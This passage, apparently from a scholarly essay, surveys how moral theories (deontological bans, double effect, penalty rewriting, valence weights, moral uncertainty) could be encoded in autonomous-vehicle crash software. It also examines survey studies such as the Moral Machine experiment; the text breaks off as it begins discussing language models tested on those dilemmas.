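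The vehicle also needs a record of who was at risk when the emergency began. Planning software recalculates the car's path many times a second. Once the car has started to swerve towards a cyclist, the swerve is its current course, and a ban that treats the current course as the default would forbid swerving back. The software therefore has to determine when the danger arose and store the course the car was on before then. Two scenes with identical positions and speeds can then require different manoeuvres if the cars' earlier courses differed.

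Taken literally, the ban is also very strict. It forbids a swerve that would certainly save a pedestrian but raise a passenger's expected harm from 0.010 to 0.011.

### The doctrine of double effect

Many deontologists would allow some redirected harm if it is only a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, is the best-known statement of this view, and they often use it to explain why someone may turn the tram but may not push the man off the footbridge. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) lists four conditions for a permissible action:

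1. The action itself is morally good or neutral.
2. The agent intends some good consequence.
3. No bad consequence is a means to that good.
4. The good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in formal logic. Engineers can use the framework to build a system that complies with the doctrine, or to check whether an existing system does. The logic still needs moral inputs. For the version in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), someone must first classify actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, and choose $\gamma$, a positive amount that the net good must exceed.

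The condition about means is easier to compute than it looks. A car with failed brakes might be heading for a crowd. It could ram a small car, whose mass would stop it before it reached the crowd, or turn into a side street and hit a similar small car there. The small car's driver faces the same harm in both cases, but only ramming uses the driver as a means. To tell the cases apart, the software can delete the small car from its simulation and run each manoeuvre again. Ramming then no longer saves the crowd, but turning into the side street still does. An engineer could similarly test a trained neural network by removing the small car and checking whether the network still chooses the same path.

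This test leaves open how closely an injury must be tied to the plan. The plan relies on the small car's mass, and would work just as well if that car's driver escaped unhurt. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a similar defence from a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot says he never needed his victims to be innocent, and that his plan would have worked equally well had they all been soldiers. Huemer assumes that supporters of the doctrine would reject this excuse. A designer could reject the equivalent excuse for the car by treating any use of an occupied car as a use of its occupants, but that is another moral decision.

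The doctrine of double effect forbids using harm as a means to a good end, but this condition would seldom decide a real emergency. When a swerving car hits someone, the harm is nearly always a side effect, because the manoeuvre would work better if the person weren't there. The decision then depends on the fourth condition, which requires weighing good effects against bad ones much as a utilitarian would. The doctrine also only classifies manoeuvres as permissible or impermissible. In an unavoidable accident, several manoeuvres may be permissible, or none, and the car needs a further rule to choose in either case.

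### Rewriting a duty as a penalty

A designer can avoid much of this complexity by expressing the duty not to redirect harm as a penalty in a manoeuvre's score. If the penalty is very large, the vehicle will avoid redirecting harm in nearly every case. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentialising. They include what the agent did in the description of each outcome, then rank the outcomes so that the right action always has the best one. For example, "one person died because I steered into him" ranks as a worse outcome than "one person died".

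Rewriting a duty as a cost appeals to engineers because a planner or learning algorithm that already minimises a cost needs no new parts and can weigh the duty against everything else the car must consider. It also requires the designer to specify how serious the duty is.

A penalty can still misrepresent the structure of a duty. Suppose a learning system loses 1,000 points each time it redirects harm, and redirecting harm once now would prevent it from doing so five times later. The system compares a loss of 1,000 with a loss of 5,000 and redirects the harm now, but someone who believed in the duty would refuse. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses this kind of case to test whether a theory contains a real constraint or merely minimizes violations.

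Learning systems also usually discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. At that rate, five later violations carry a smaller total penalty than one immediate violation if they are at least 16 steps away. The system would then comply with the duty, but only because of a setting that engineers choose for other reasons. A designer could count only violations in the present action, but an algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards over time also counts later ones.

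Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes. In 2011 Campbell Brown argued that some cannot, at least if the ranking has to be the same for every agent. His examples include theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. If the right action is the one with the best outcome, at least one of a finite set of options must be right.

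In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) argues that an agent trained on moral rewards can implement only theories that can be consequentialised, so engineers who choose this method take a side in this unsettled debate. She also objects that rewards give no direct control over conflicts between duties, because nobody states the priorities and the agent has to work them out from the relative size of the rewards.

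For vehicles, the first of these arguments is weaker than it seems. A reward can express most of the bans proposed for crashes, because it can depend on the action as well as the result, and a designer can add the car's earlier course to the system's inputs. A reward cannot express the verdict that every manoeuvre is wrong, but that verdict would not help the car choose one. The point about control is stronger. After a crash, investigators who asked why the car had hit a cyclist would find a sum of penalties, and they might not find anyone who had decided that a cyclist's safety should come second in such a case.

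### Training an agent on reasons

Dargasz's alternative keeps reinforcement learning for movement but takes moral decisions out of the reward. Her test world is a narrow bridge that a delivery robot has to cross. People sometimes stand on the bridge, where the robot could push them off, and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless it rescues them. The agent works as follows:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water".
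2. Each fact triggers any rule the agent has learned for it, for instance that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue.
3. If the agent cannot fulfil two obligations together, the one with higher priority prevails. If the priorities do not settle the matter, the agent chooses at random between the consistent sets of obligations.
4. For an obligation that sets a limit, such as not pushing anyone, a filter known as a shield blocks every action that would break it. For an obligation that sets a goal, such as a rescue, a separate network trained for that task takes control.
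5. When the agent acts wrongly, a "moral judge" names the obligation it missed and the fact that supports it. The agent adds this rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

The agent begins with no rules and builds up its list case by case. An investigator can read the list, and correcting one priority does not require new values for every reward. Dargasz reports that her prototype learned its duties this way and acted on them. But the judge in her experiments was a program with fixed rules, so the results show that the agent can recover rules somebody has already written. Human judges who contradicted each other from case to case would be a much harder test.

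The method also handles probability poorly. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the bridge depend on how likely the robot is to push someone off and how likely the rescue is to succeed. An agent with a fixed priority for rescue ignores both. It would push past a person to gain a slim chance of saving someone else, even if the person it pushed would almost certainly fall in and drown. This is a serious defect for a car in an emergency, where nearly every relevant fact is uncertain.

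### Priorities that no single score can express

A designer might prefer a strict lexicographic order to penalties or learned rules. Such an order compares outcomes by harm to pedestrians first and considers harm to passengers only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent this order when both harms vary continuously.

To prove this, let $a$ be the harm to pedestrians and $b$ the harm to passengers, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose such a score exists. For every value of $a$, the outcome $(a,0)$ is better than $(a,1)$, so there is a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of $a$ cannot overlap, because any outcome with less harm to pedestrians outranks every outcome with more. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be a different fraction for every value of $a$. But a numbered list can include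 every fraction, and no numbered list can include every value between 0 and 1, so the score cannot exist.

Large weights can reproduce the strict order when there are finitely many options. Suppose the software rounds harm to pedestrians to the nearest 0.01, and total harm to passengers never exceeds 4. With the score $Wa+b$, any $W$ above 400 gives the same choices as the strict order, because the smallest difference in $a$ then outweighs the largest difference in $b$. Finer measurement requires a larger weight, but at a weight of $10^{16}$, ordinary computer arithmetic can round away small differences in passengers' harm.

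A programmed planner can compare one priority at a time without a combined score, so Debreu's theorem is only a modest obstacle for it. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for a system that learns from a single reward. The harder problem is that under a strict order, the passengers' safety would count only when the estimates for higher priorities tied exactly, and continuous estimates almost never do.

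### Absolute bans and uncertain facts

Deontologists who hold that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences face a related problem, because it is seldom certain whether a vehicle's manoeuvre will be of a forbidden kind. Jackson and Smith's influential paper *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) uses this kind of uncertainty to argue against absolute duties. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives. A rescuer could stop him only by killing him, but doesn't know whether he is endangering them deliberately.

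Huemer sets out three ways to apply an absolute ban under uncertainty. If the ban covers every action with any chance of breaking it, it forbids almost everything, including driving to the shops. If it covers only actions that are certain to break it, it never applies. The remaining option is to set a threshold $t$. The ban applies when the probability of a violation exceeds $t$, and below $t$ a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

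A threshold leads to contradictions when actions are combined. If the threshold $t$ is 1% and two independent actions each carry a 0.9% chance of a violation, each may be permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. But together they carry about a 1.8% chance of a violation, so performing both is forbidden.

For a vehicle, the difficulty arises within a single swerve. Suppose a four-second manoeuvre carries a 2% chance of killing a bystander, and the software makes a new decision every half-second. Each of the eight decisions then adds about 0.25%, which is well below the threshold, although the risk of the whole manoeuvre is well above it. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the length of the planning cycle, which has no moral significance.

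Some defenders of absolute duties appeal to the doctrine of double effect, arguing that agents can be certain of their own intentions even when they cannot be certain of results. Huemer answers that agents may still be unsure whether the person they intend to harm is innocent. Other defenders propose applying the threshold to whole sequences of actions. Huemer's counterexample is a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, it will almost certainly punish an innocent person, so the proposal would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. It would forbid a large fleet of cars for the same reason.

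A more promising reply bases the ban on what each individual can object to. No action may expose any one person to more than a certain risk, but small risks to different people are not added together. This removes the contradiction in most cases. Huemer objects with an example in which the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the rule forbids the shooting and permits the bombing. The example is far-fetched, but it has the same structure as a car's choice between exposing one person to a risk just above the limit and exposing many people to risks just below it.

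Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. He imagines someone with a ticket to a game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5, while keeping a promise counts as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If the probability that he promised is $p$, painting has probability $p$ of an outcome worth at least 20, and the game has probability $1-p$. Once $p$ reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney argues that nobody could then have a reason to prefer the game.

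The argument has the merit of needing very few assumptions about attitudes to risk, but its threshold of one half depends on treating a kept duty as infinitely good. If keeping the promise had only ordinary value, this standard would favour painting only when the promise was certain. The threshold is also far too permissive for a car, since the ban would not cover an action with a 49% chance of wrongfully killing someone.

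In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach accepts part of the criticism. He proves that a ban cannot give consistent guidance if it permits some risks, forbids others, and judges each action only by that action's own possible outcomes and their probabilities. He argues that a ban can avoid this problem if it compares the available actions, for example by forbidding any action that carries more wrongful risk than an alternative. Such a rule suits unavoidable accidents well, because some manoeuvre always has the least wrongful risk. In ordinary traffic it would be much too demanding, because staying parked carries less wrongful risk than driving.

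Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute bans. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ has the weight $pW$. Suppose each death has a weight of 1 and killing a previously safe bystander adds 2. A swerve with a 30% chance of killing a bystander then has a weight of $0.3\times 3=0.9$. If staying on course has an 80% chance of killing one person, its weight is 0.8 and the car stays on course. If it has an 80% chance of killing two people, its weight is 1.6 and the car swerves.

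Tarsney thinks that finite weights give up most of what made deontology distinctive. For a vehicle, that loss seems acceptable, because the alternative is to ignore some risks altogether. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities badly damages an agent's ability to make rational decisions. With a finite weight, redirected harm still counts as worse than other harm, and the result is the same, apart from rounding, however the software divides a manoeuvre into steps. The weight can also be as large as the public wants.

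### Ethical Valence Theory

Weights raise the question of who may claim protection, and how strongly. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a decision procedure around that question. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to suffer harm, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is more severe. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting that kind of person. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

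The procedure begins only when every action would endanger the passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule. For each road user the software then calculates

$$h = c\,\lVert v_f - v_i\rVert,\qquad c=\frac{1}{1-P}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_f$ are the road user's velocities before and after the collision and $P$ is the probability of a serious injury at that speed difference. It averages the result over the places where the car might end up, because a manoeuvre succeeds with a probability of only 80% or 90%.

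Valences come from a list. In an illustration based on survey findings, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. The two profiles use these ranks differently:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's passengers, as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe.

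A risk counts as severe above a certain change of speed, for example 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for people in a frontal crash.

In the worked example, an automated car carrying three passengers must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the automated car the lowest. The table gives the expected harms.

| Initial speed | Collision | Automated car | Oncoming car | Pedestrian |
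|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Oncoming car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Oncoming car | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

At 15 m/s every collision counts as severe. The altruist car therefore minimises harm to its own passengers instead of protecting the pedestrian, and runs the pedestrian over, while the egoist car hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s the collisions with the pedestrian and the wall fall below the severity limits, so the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the pedestrian.

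Both rules make some sense as a compromise, but their names could mislead a buyer, since the "egoist" car sacrifices its passengers in the more dangerous crash. The choice also reverses at the severity limit, so a small error in the estimated speed could change who is hit.

The harm formula also shares a weakness with the earlier simulation by de Moura and colleagues. The factor $c$ should represent vulnerability, but it has the same value for the pedestrian as for passengers who hit the wall, about 1.11 at the higher speed and 1 at the lower.

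Evans and colleagues want the theory to consider claims individually and never add them together. Their way of ranking groups is hard to reconcile with that aim, because it favours the vehicle or group with more high-valence people. Age can also count twice, because an old person is more easily injured, which strengthens their claim, and may have a different social rank, which changes their valence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that valences may discriminate unfairly, and that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by age or gender. Under that restriction, the list of valences would distinguish only between types of road user.

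The 2023 version of the theory no longer treats the vehicle as a moral agent. Evans and colleagues argue that a machine does not understand what its numbers mean. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men and never old women. The machine has no view about age or sex, but people can rightly call the result discriminatory, and the remedy is to change the program. The same reasoning changes how the doctrine of double effect applies, because if a car intends nothing, the intentions that matter are those of its designers.

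In this version valences also change from ranks into weights. The utilitarian rule, for instance, now minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,h_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$'s valence. Suppose a child has a weight of 3 and an adult a weight of 1. A car that must expose either the child to a harm of 0.2 or an adult to 0.5 protects the child, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. It would protect three adults at 0.3 each, whose total is 0.9. A strict ranking with the child at the top would protect the child in both cases. Evans and colleagues suggest finding the weights by agreeing on the right answer in a set of standard cases and searching for values that produce those answers. The weights also apply in ordinary driving, where the car keeps a greater distance from people with stronger claims.

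Their contractarian rule gives the car a duty to keep to the traffic code, even in an emergency, and a duty not to endanger people who had no part in creating the danger, for example by driving onto the pavement. Within those limits, the car reduces the largest expected harm to any one person, provided that everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold. This is a workable way to combine duties with a formula, because the software removes forbidden manoeuvres before it compares harms. The rule still needs a definition of who is involved and a fallback for when no lawful manoeuvre remains.

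### Virtue and the Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Virtue ethics is harder to write as a formula because it judges character. In 2020, the neuroethicist Veljko Dubljević proposed a way to include it using the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which he and Eric Racine had developed to explain human moral judgement. According to the model, people quickly judge the agent's character and intentions, the deed and its consequences as positive or negative, then combine these judgements. For example, they judge someone who breaks a law with good intentions and a good result less harshly than they would judge the deed alone.

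The model covers more of ordinary morality than any single theory, but it doesn't specify an objective until someone assigns weights to its three parts. The agent part is especially difficult for a car. If the agent is the vehicle, it has no character to assess. If the agent is another road user, the sensors can detect that he ran a red light but not whether he was rushing to a hospital.

### Uncertainty between theories

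A designer may find something plausible in several of these theories and be sure of none. One response is to treat moral theories like uncertain forecasts. The designer gives each theory $T$ a credence $C(T)$, a probability that it is correct, and the vehicle chooses the manoeuvre with the highest expected moral value:

$$\sum_T C(T)\,V_T(u)$$

where $V_T(u)$ is the value of manoeuvre $u$ according to theory $T$. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim applied this idea to autonomous vehicles in 2017.

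Weighting each theory's values by the designer's credence in it and adding them up makes sense only if the theories share a scale. Suppose a designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a ban on redirecting harm, and a swerve would save two lives on balance but break the ban. If breaking the ban is as bad as losing $k$ lives, the swerve has an expected value of $0.6\times 2-0.4k$, so the car should swerve only when $k$ is below 3. But utilitarians think that $k$ is zero, and absolutists think that no number of lives is equivalent, so neither theory provides a value of $k$ that both accept. If the designer represents an absolute ban by minus infinity, even a 1% credence in it outweighs every other consideration. If every manoeuvre breaks one of two such bans, they all score minus infinity and the sum cannot rank them.

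The designer could instead rescale each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 in every accident. This puts the theories on a common scale but removes information about how much is at stake in each accident. For a utilitarian theory, a difference of 0.06 expected deaths between the best and worst manoeuvres would count as much as a difference of 30.

Voting avoids the exchange rate because it uses only rankings. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to their credences. He favoured the Borda count, in which an option earns one point from a theory for each option it beats. Here is an invented case with three manoeuvres:

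| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | right, left, stay |
| Maximin | 0.35 | left, right, stay |
| Ban on redirecting harm | 0.25 | stay, left, right |

Swerving left scores $0.40\times 1+0.35\times 2+0.25\times 1=1.35$, swerving right scores 1.15 and staying scores 0.50, so the car swerves left. This is a sensible compromise, since none of the theories ranks swerving left last.

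Now suppose the software also considers a second path to the right, almost identical to the first, and every theory ranks it directly below the original. Right then scores 2.15 and left 1.95, so the car goes right, although nothing about the accident has changed. Planners routinely compare hundreds of nearly identical paths, so the result of a Borda vote could depend on how many paths the software happened to sample on each side of the road. Engineers could group similar paths before the vote, but they would have to decide how similar two paths must be to count as one.

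The credences also need a source. Some philosophers, among them Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that what a person ought to do depends on her moral beliefs, because confidence in a bad theory does not excuse bad behaviour. The objection is stronger against a manufacturer, whose confidence in maximin gives a cyclist no reason to accept the result. Credences drawn from road users would be easier to defend, but someone would first have to find out what those people think.

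## What surveys ask and find

Road users' opinions could supply those credences, and also the weights that the formulas leave open. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys conducted in 2015. All 1,928 participants lived in the United States. They found the surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 25 cents each.

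### Six surveys about sacrificing passengers

In the first study, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or 10 pedestrians, and 76% of them thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also marked the most moral way to program such cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. They expected real cars to be programmed to protect the passenger more than this, with a median of 70.

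The second study, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved until it matched the level in the first study. A formula that only counts deaths gives the same score to losing one passenger or one pedestrian, so most participants were considering something besides the number of deaths. Their answers don't show what it was, because the car had to swerve into an obstacle to save the pedestrian. Someone who disapproved might have put the passenger first or objected to the swerve.

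In the third study, 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a co-worker or a relative. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which later put this study's questions to language models, describes a scene in which the respondent and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can spare the pedestrians only by plunging into the river. Imagining a relative in the car lowered the moral rating of the sacrifice, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale, probably between 54 and 66. Participants were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative. Their median likelihood of buying it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

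In the fourth study, 267 people each divided 100 points among algorithms three times, according to how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save 10 people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerved into a pedestrian to save 10 others scored well on all three. This second result makes it harder to justify a ban on redirecting harm by appealing to public opinion, because the pedestrian was safe until the car swerved.

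The last two studies concerned the law. In the fifth, 376 people rated self-sacrifice as equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median rating of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of people, but average support for such a law was below the scale's midpoint even when the algorithm would save 10 lives. In the sixth, 393 people considered government regulation of such cars. Support was again below the midpoint, and the median likelihood of buying one fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it.

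Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people want others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but want their own car to protect them. Regulation is the usual remedy, but the researchers warn that it could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer vehicles. Suppose, hypothetically, that automated cars would prevent 900 deaths a year and a casualty-minimising crash rule would prevent 5 more. Delaying the cars by one year would then result in as many extra deaths as the rule would prevent in 180 years.

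The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that regulation would cause a delay is weaker. Participants said how likely they were to buy a car right after imagining themselves or their child dying in a very rare kind of crash. Someone choosing a car would also consider price, convenience and overall safety. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue and may not last.

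An engineer training a vehicle on public opinion would also have to decide which opinion to use, because the same people gave different answers about what is moral, what they would buy and what the law should require. A vehicle whose reward was learned from their moral judgements would sometimes sacrifice its passenger, but it would do so much less often if the reward were learned from what they would buy.

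### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then planned a much larger survey with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that opened in June 2016 and presented dilemmas as a kind of game. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group of one to five characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. The user clicks the outcome they prefer. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a doctor, a dog and a cat.

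Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two testing each of six attributes (species, number, age, fitness, gender and social status) and one that was entirely random. The website randomised three further attributes in every dilemma: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians had a green or red signal. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas. The table lists the nine attributes from the strongest effect to the weakest.

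| Attribute | Users more often spared | Over | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans | Pets | Equal numbers on each side |
| Number | More characters | Fewer | The same group with and without extra members |
| Age | Younger | Older | Children, adults and elderly people of the same sex |
| Law | People crossing on green | People crossing on red | Pedestrians against pedestrians |
| Social status | Executives | Homeless people | Equal numbers on each side |
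| Fitness | Fitter people | Larger people | Large, average and athletic people of the same sex |
| Gender | Women | Men | The same role, such as two doctors |
| Position | Pedestrians | Passengers | Dilemmas without crossing signals |
| Manoeuvre | Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | All dilemmas |

A single answer reveals little. In one dilemma, the car can kill three elderly people crossing on red or swerve and kill its own passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A user who saves the passengers may care about age, the law or people inside the car. Because the website varied these attributes at random, averaging over many dilemmas separates them. For age, the effect is

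$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared}\mid\text{younger}) - P(\text{spared}\mid\text{older})$$

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to estimate how each attribute affected whether users spared a group. They treated each side of each dilemma as one observation, scored it 1 if the user spared that group and 0 otherwise, and fitted a linear regression of the score on the attribute. They weighted the observations to correct for combinations that the website showed more often than others. The resulting estimate is called the attribute's average marginal component effect.

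Users had to spare exactly one side, so the effect of 0.49 for age means that they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The effects for species and number were larger. The smallest effect, 0.06, was for staying on course, which users preferred by roughly 53% to 47%. With so many answers, the sampling error is negligible, and the standard error for age is 0.0008.

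Whether people were passengers or pedestrians had nearly as small an effect, with Moral Machine users slightly favouring pedestrians. That conflicts with the 2015 finding that few people would sacrifice one passenger for one pedestrian. In the earlier study the passenger died only if the car swerved, which was not always the case in the Moral Machine, and this may explain part of the difference. The wording and viewpoint also differed, so neither result is a safe basis for weighing passengers against pedestrians.

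An engineer also could not copy an effect into a cost function as a weight, because its size depends on the mix of dilemmas. The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. If half of them had set two groups of the same age against each other, each group in those dilemmas would have been spared half the time on average, and the overall effect would have dropped from 0.49 to about 0.25. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that adding such dilemmas would halve five of the nine effects and increase three others. The finding that age has eight times the effect of staying on course therefore holds only for the set of dilemmas they chose.

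### Who answered, and where they live

By December 2017, some 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions, in ten languages. They had heard of the website and chosen to play. Among those who filled in an optional questionnaire, most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion somewhat affected how strong people's preferences were, but no group that Awad and colleagues compared reversed any of the nine preferences.

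Awad and colleagues also checked whether their unusual sample distorted the American results, by reweighting respondents to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. Only the pedestrian–passenger result changed noticeably. This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting assumes that a woman of 60 who sought out the website, for example, thinks like other women of 60. They concede that this is a strong assumption, and they made the check for only one of the 130 countries they compared.

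To compare countries, they took the nine effects for each one with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale and grouped the countries whose profiles were most similar. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries with a Confucian tradition, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
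- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for younger people and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, but favoured humans over pets less strongly than others did. The weight given to the law and to sparing pedestrians over passengers was similar across all three clusters.

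Some differences correlated with social conditions. Respondents in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and those in richer countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed on red. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Awad and colleagues reasonably read such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable. But if living with inequality teaches people to value the rich more, a vehicle trained on their answers would also favour the rich when choosing whom to spare.

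Published country scores are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores from the project's website to test robots. For saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. The website rescales each preference across 117 countries, so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. Japan's zero therefore means only that its preference was the weakest. A designer who used that score as a weight would wrongly build cars for Japan that ignored how many people they hit.

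### What the answers leave undecided

Every character in the Moral Machine either certainly died or certainly lived. Awad and colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. If each person's expected harm is either 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the sum of harms and the sum of squared harms always agree. Leximin agrees with them too, as it did in the trolley case, so the survey responses cannot help anyone choose between these formulas.

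A user who saves three people rather than two could therefore be following any of these rules. The rules give different results only when harms take values in between, as they do on a road and did in the earlier choice between endangering one person and a hundred. A designer cannot determine which rule the public prefers from forty million answers about certain deaths, or from the 2015 surveys, whose outcomes were also certain. The answers also don't show how people would weigh a death against an injury, because the dilemmas contained no injuries.

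Users also had to pick one of two outcomes. They could not say that both were equally acceptable or ask for a random choice, so the average does not show how many were indifferent. An effect of 0.49 would appear if 74.5% of people always saved the younger group and the rest always saved the older one, or if 49% always saved the younger group and 51% had no view and clicked at random. In the second population, nobody favours the old, and a majority might be content with a rule that ignored age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent wish for unequal treatment to this format, and experiments that change the question have tested their claim.

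A vehicle's sensors cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, so preferences about these attributes are of little use to it. A vehicle can detect whether it is about to swerve and whether a person is inside or outside it, but respondents had the weakest preferences about those two attributes. The survey's most usable findings are that people want vehicles to spare humans before animals and larger groups before smaller ones, though a designer would probably have included both preferences without a survey.

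### Whether popular answers can justify a rule

Some critics object to taking moral rules from a poll. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that engineers who judge an algorithm by its agreement with the Moral Machine survey are using survey data in place of moral facts. The survey shows what people prefer, which does not entail what a machine ought to do. He adds that philosophers never meant trolley cases to have answers that could serve as a test. He also cites Hubert Etienne, who argued in 2020 that this approach replaces fairness and rightness with social acceptability, and that opinions on such dilemmas may be volatile.

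*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also objects that respondents' answers may express personal desires and prejudices rather than values such as equality and justice. The preference for executives over homeless people is the obvious example. A website that asks users to choose between the two invites them to rank people, even if they would not have thought to do so themselves.

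Awad and colleagues reply that they never proposed to let the public decide. They say in their supplementary material that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others, and do not suggest that vehicles should discriminate on any basis in the survey. They think policymakers should know public opinion on age but need not follow it. They argue that regulators who give children no special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They add that even a rule every ethicist accepted would be useless if the public refused to share the road with cars that followed it.

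This is a good defence of conducting the survey, but it does not fully cover what Awad and colleagues say about how the results might be used. They also look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled them. LaCroix notes that three of them co-wrote *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which turns the same kind of data into an automated decision rule.

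A regulator can use survey results to inform a decision, accepting the preference for larger groups and rejecting the one for executives. A learning system rewarded for matching people's answers is trained to reproduce every regularity in the data, including any prejudice. If public views are to inform a trained vehicle's behaviour rather than determine it, someone has to decide before training which preferences may count. LaCroix's objection applies to that decision too, because survey results cannot settle it.

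The complaint about discrimination is easier to address. An engineer can leave out the dilemmas that test status, gender and fitness, as the law may require anyway, and keep those about number. This works less well if the system learns from images of people, because clothing and posture could still reveal status. The worry about volatility becomes more serious in training, because a reward model preserves people's opinions from the time they answered. In the accepted manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues say that preferences may well change once automated vehicles face real dilemmas and named people die as a result.

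Self-selection also matters when survey responses are used for training. Awad and colleagues argue that their sample resembles the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. But early adopters will mostly be passengers, and a crash rule must also be justifiable to the pedestrians and cyclists it puts at risk. These include elderly people and people without internet access, whose views the survey is least likely to have captured.

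### The survey as a yardstick for language models

Since at least 2024, researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and compared their choices with the answers that people gave years before. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models on thousands of dilemmas. He calculated the nine effects for each and measured their distance from the human averages:

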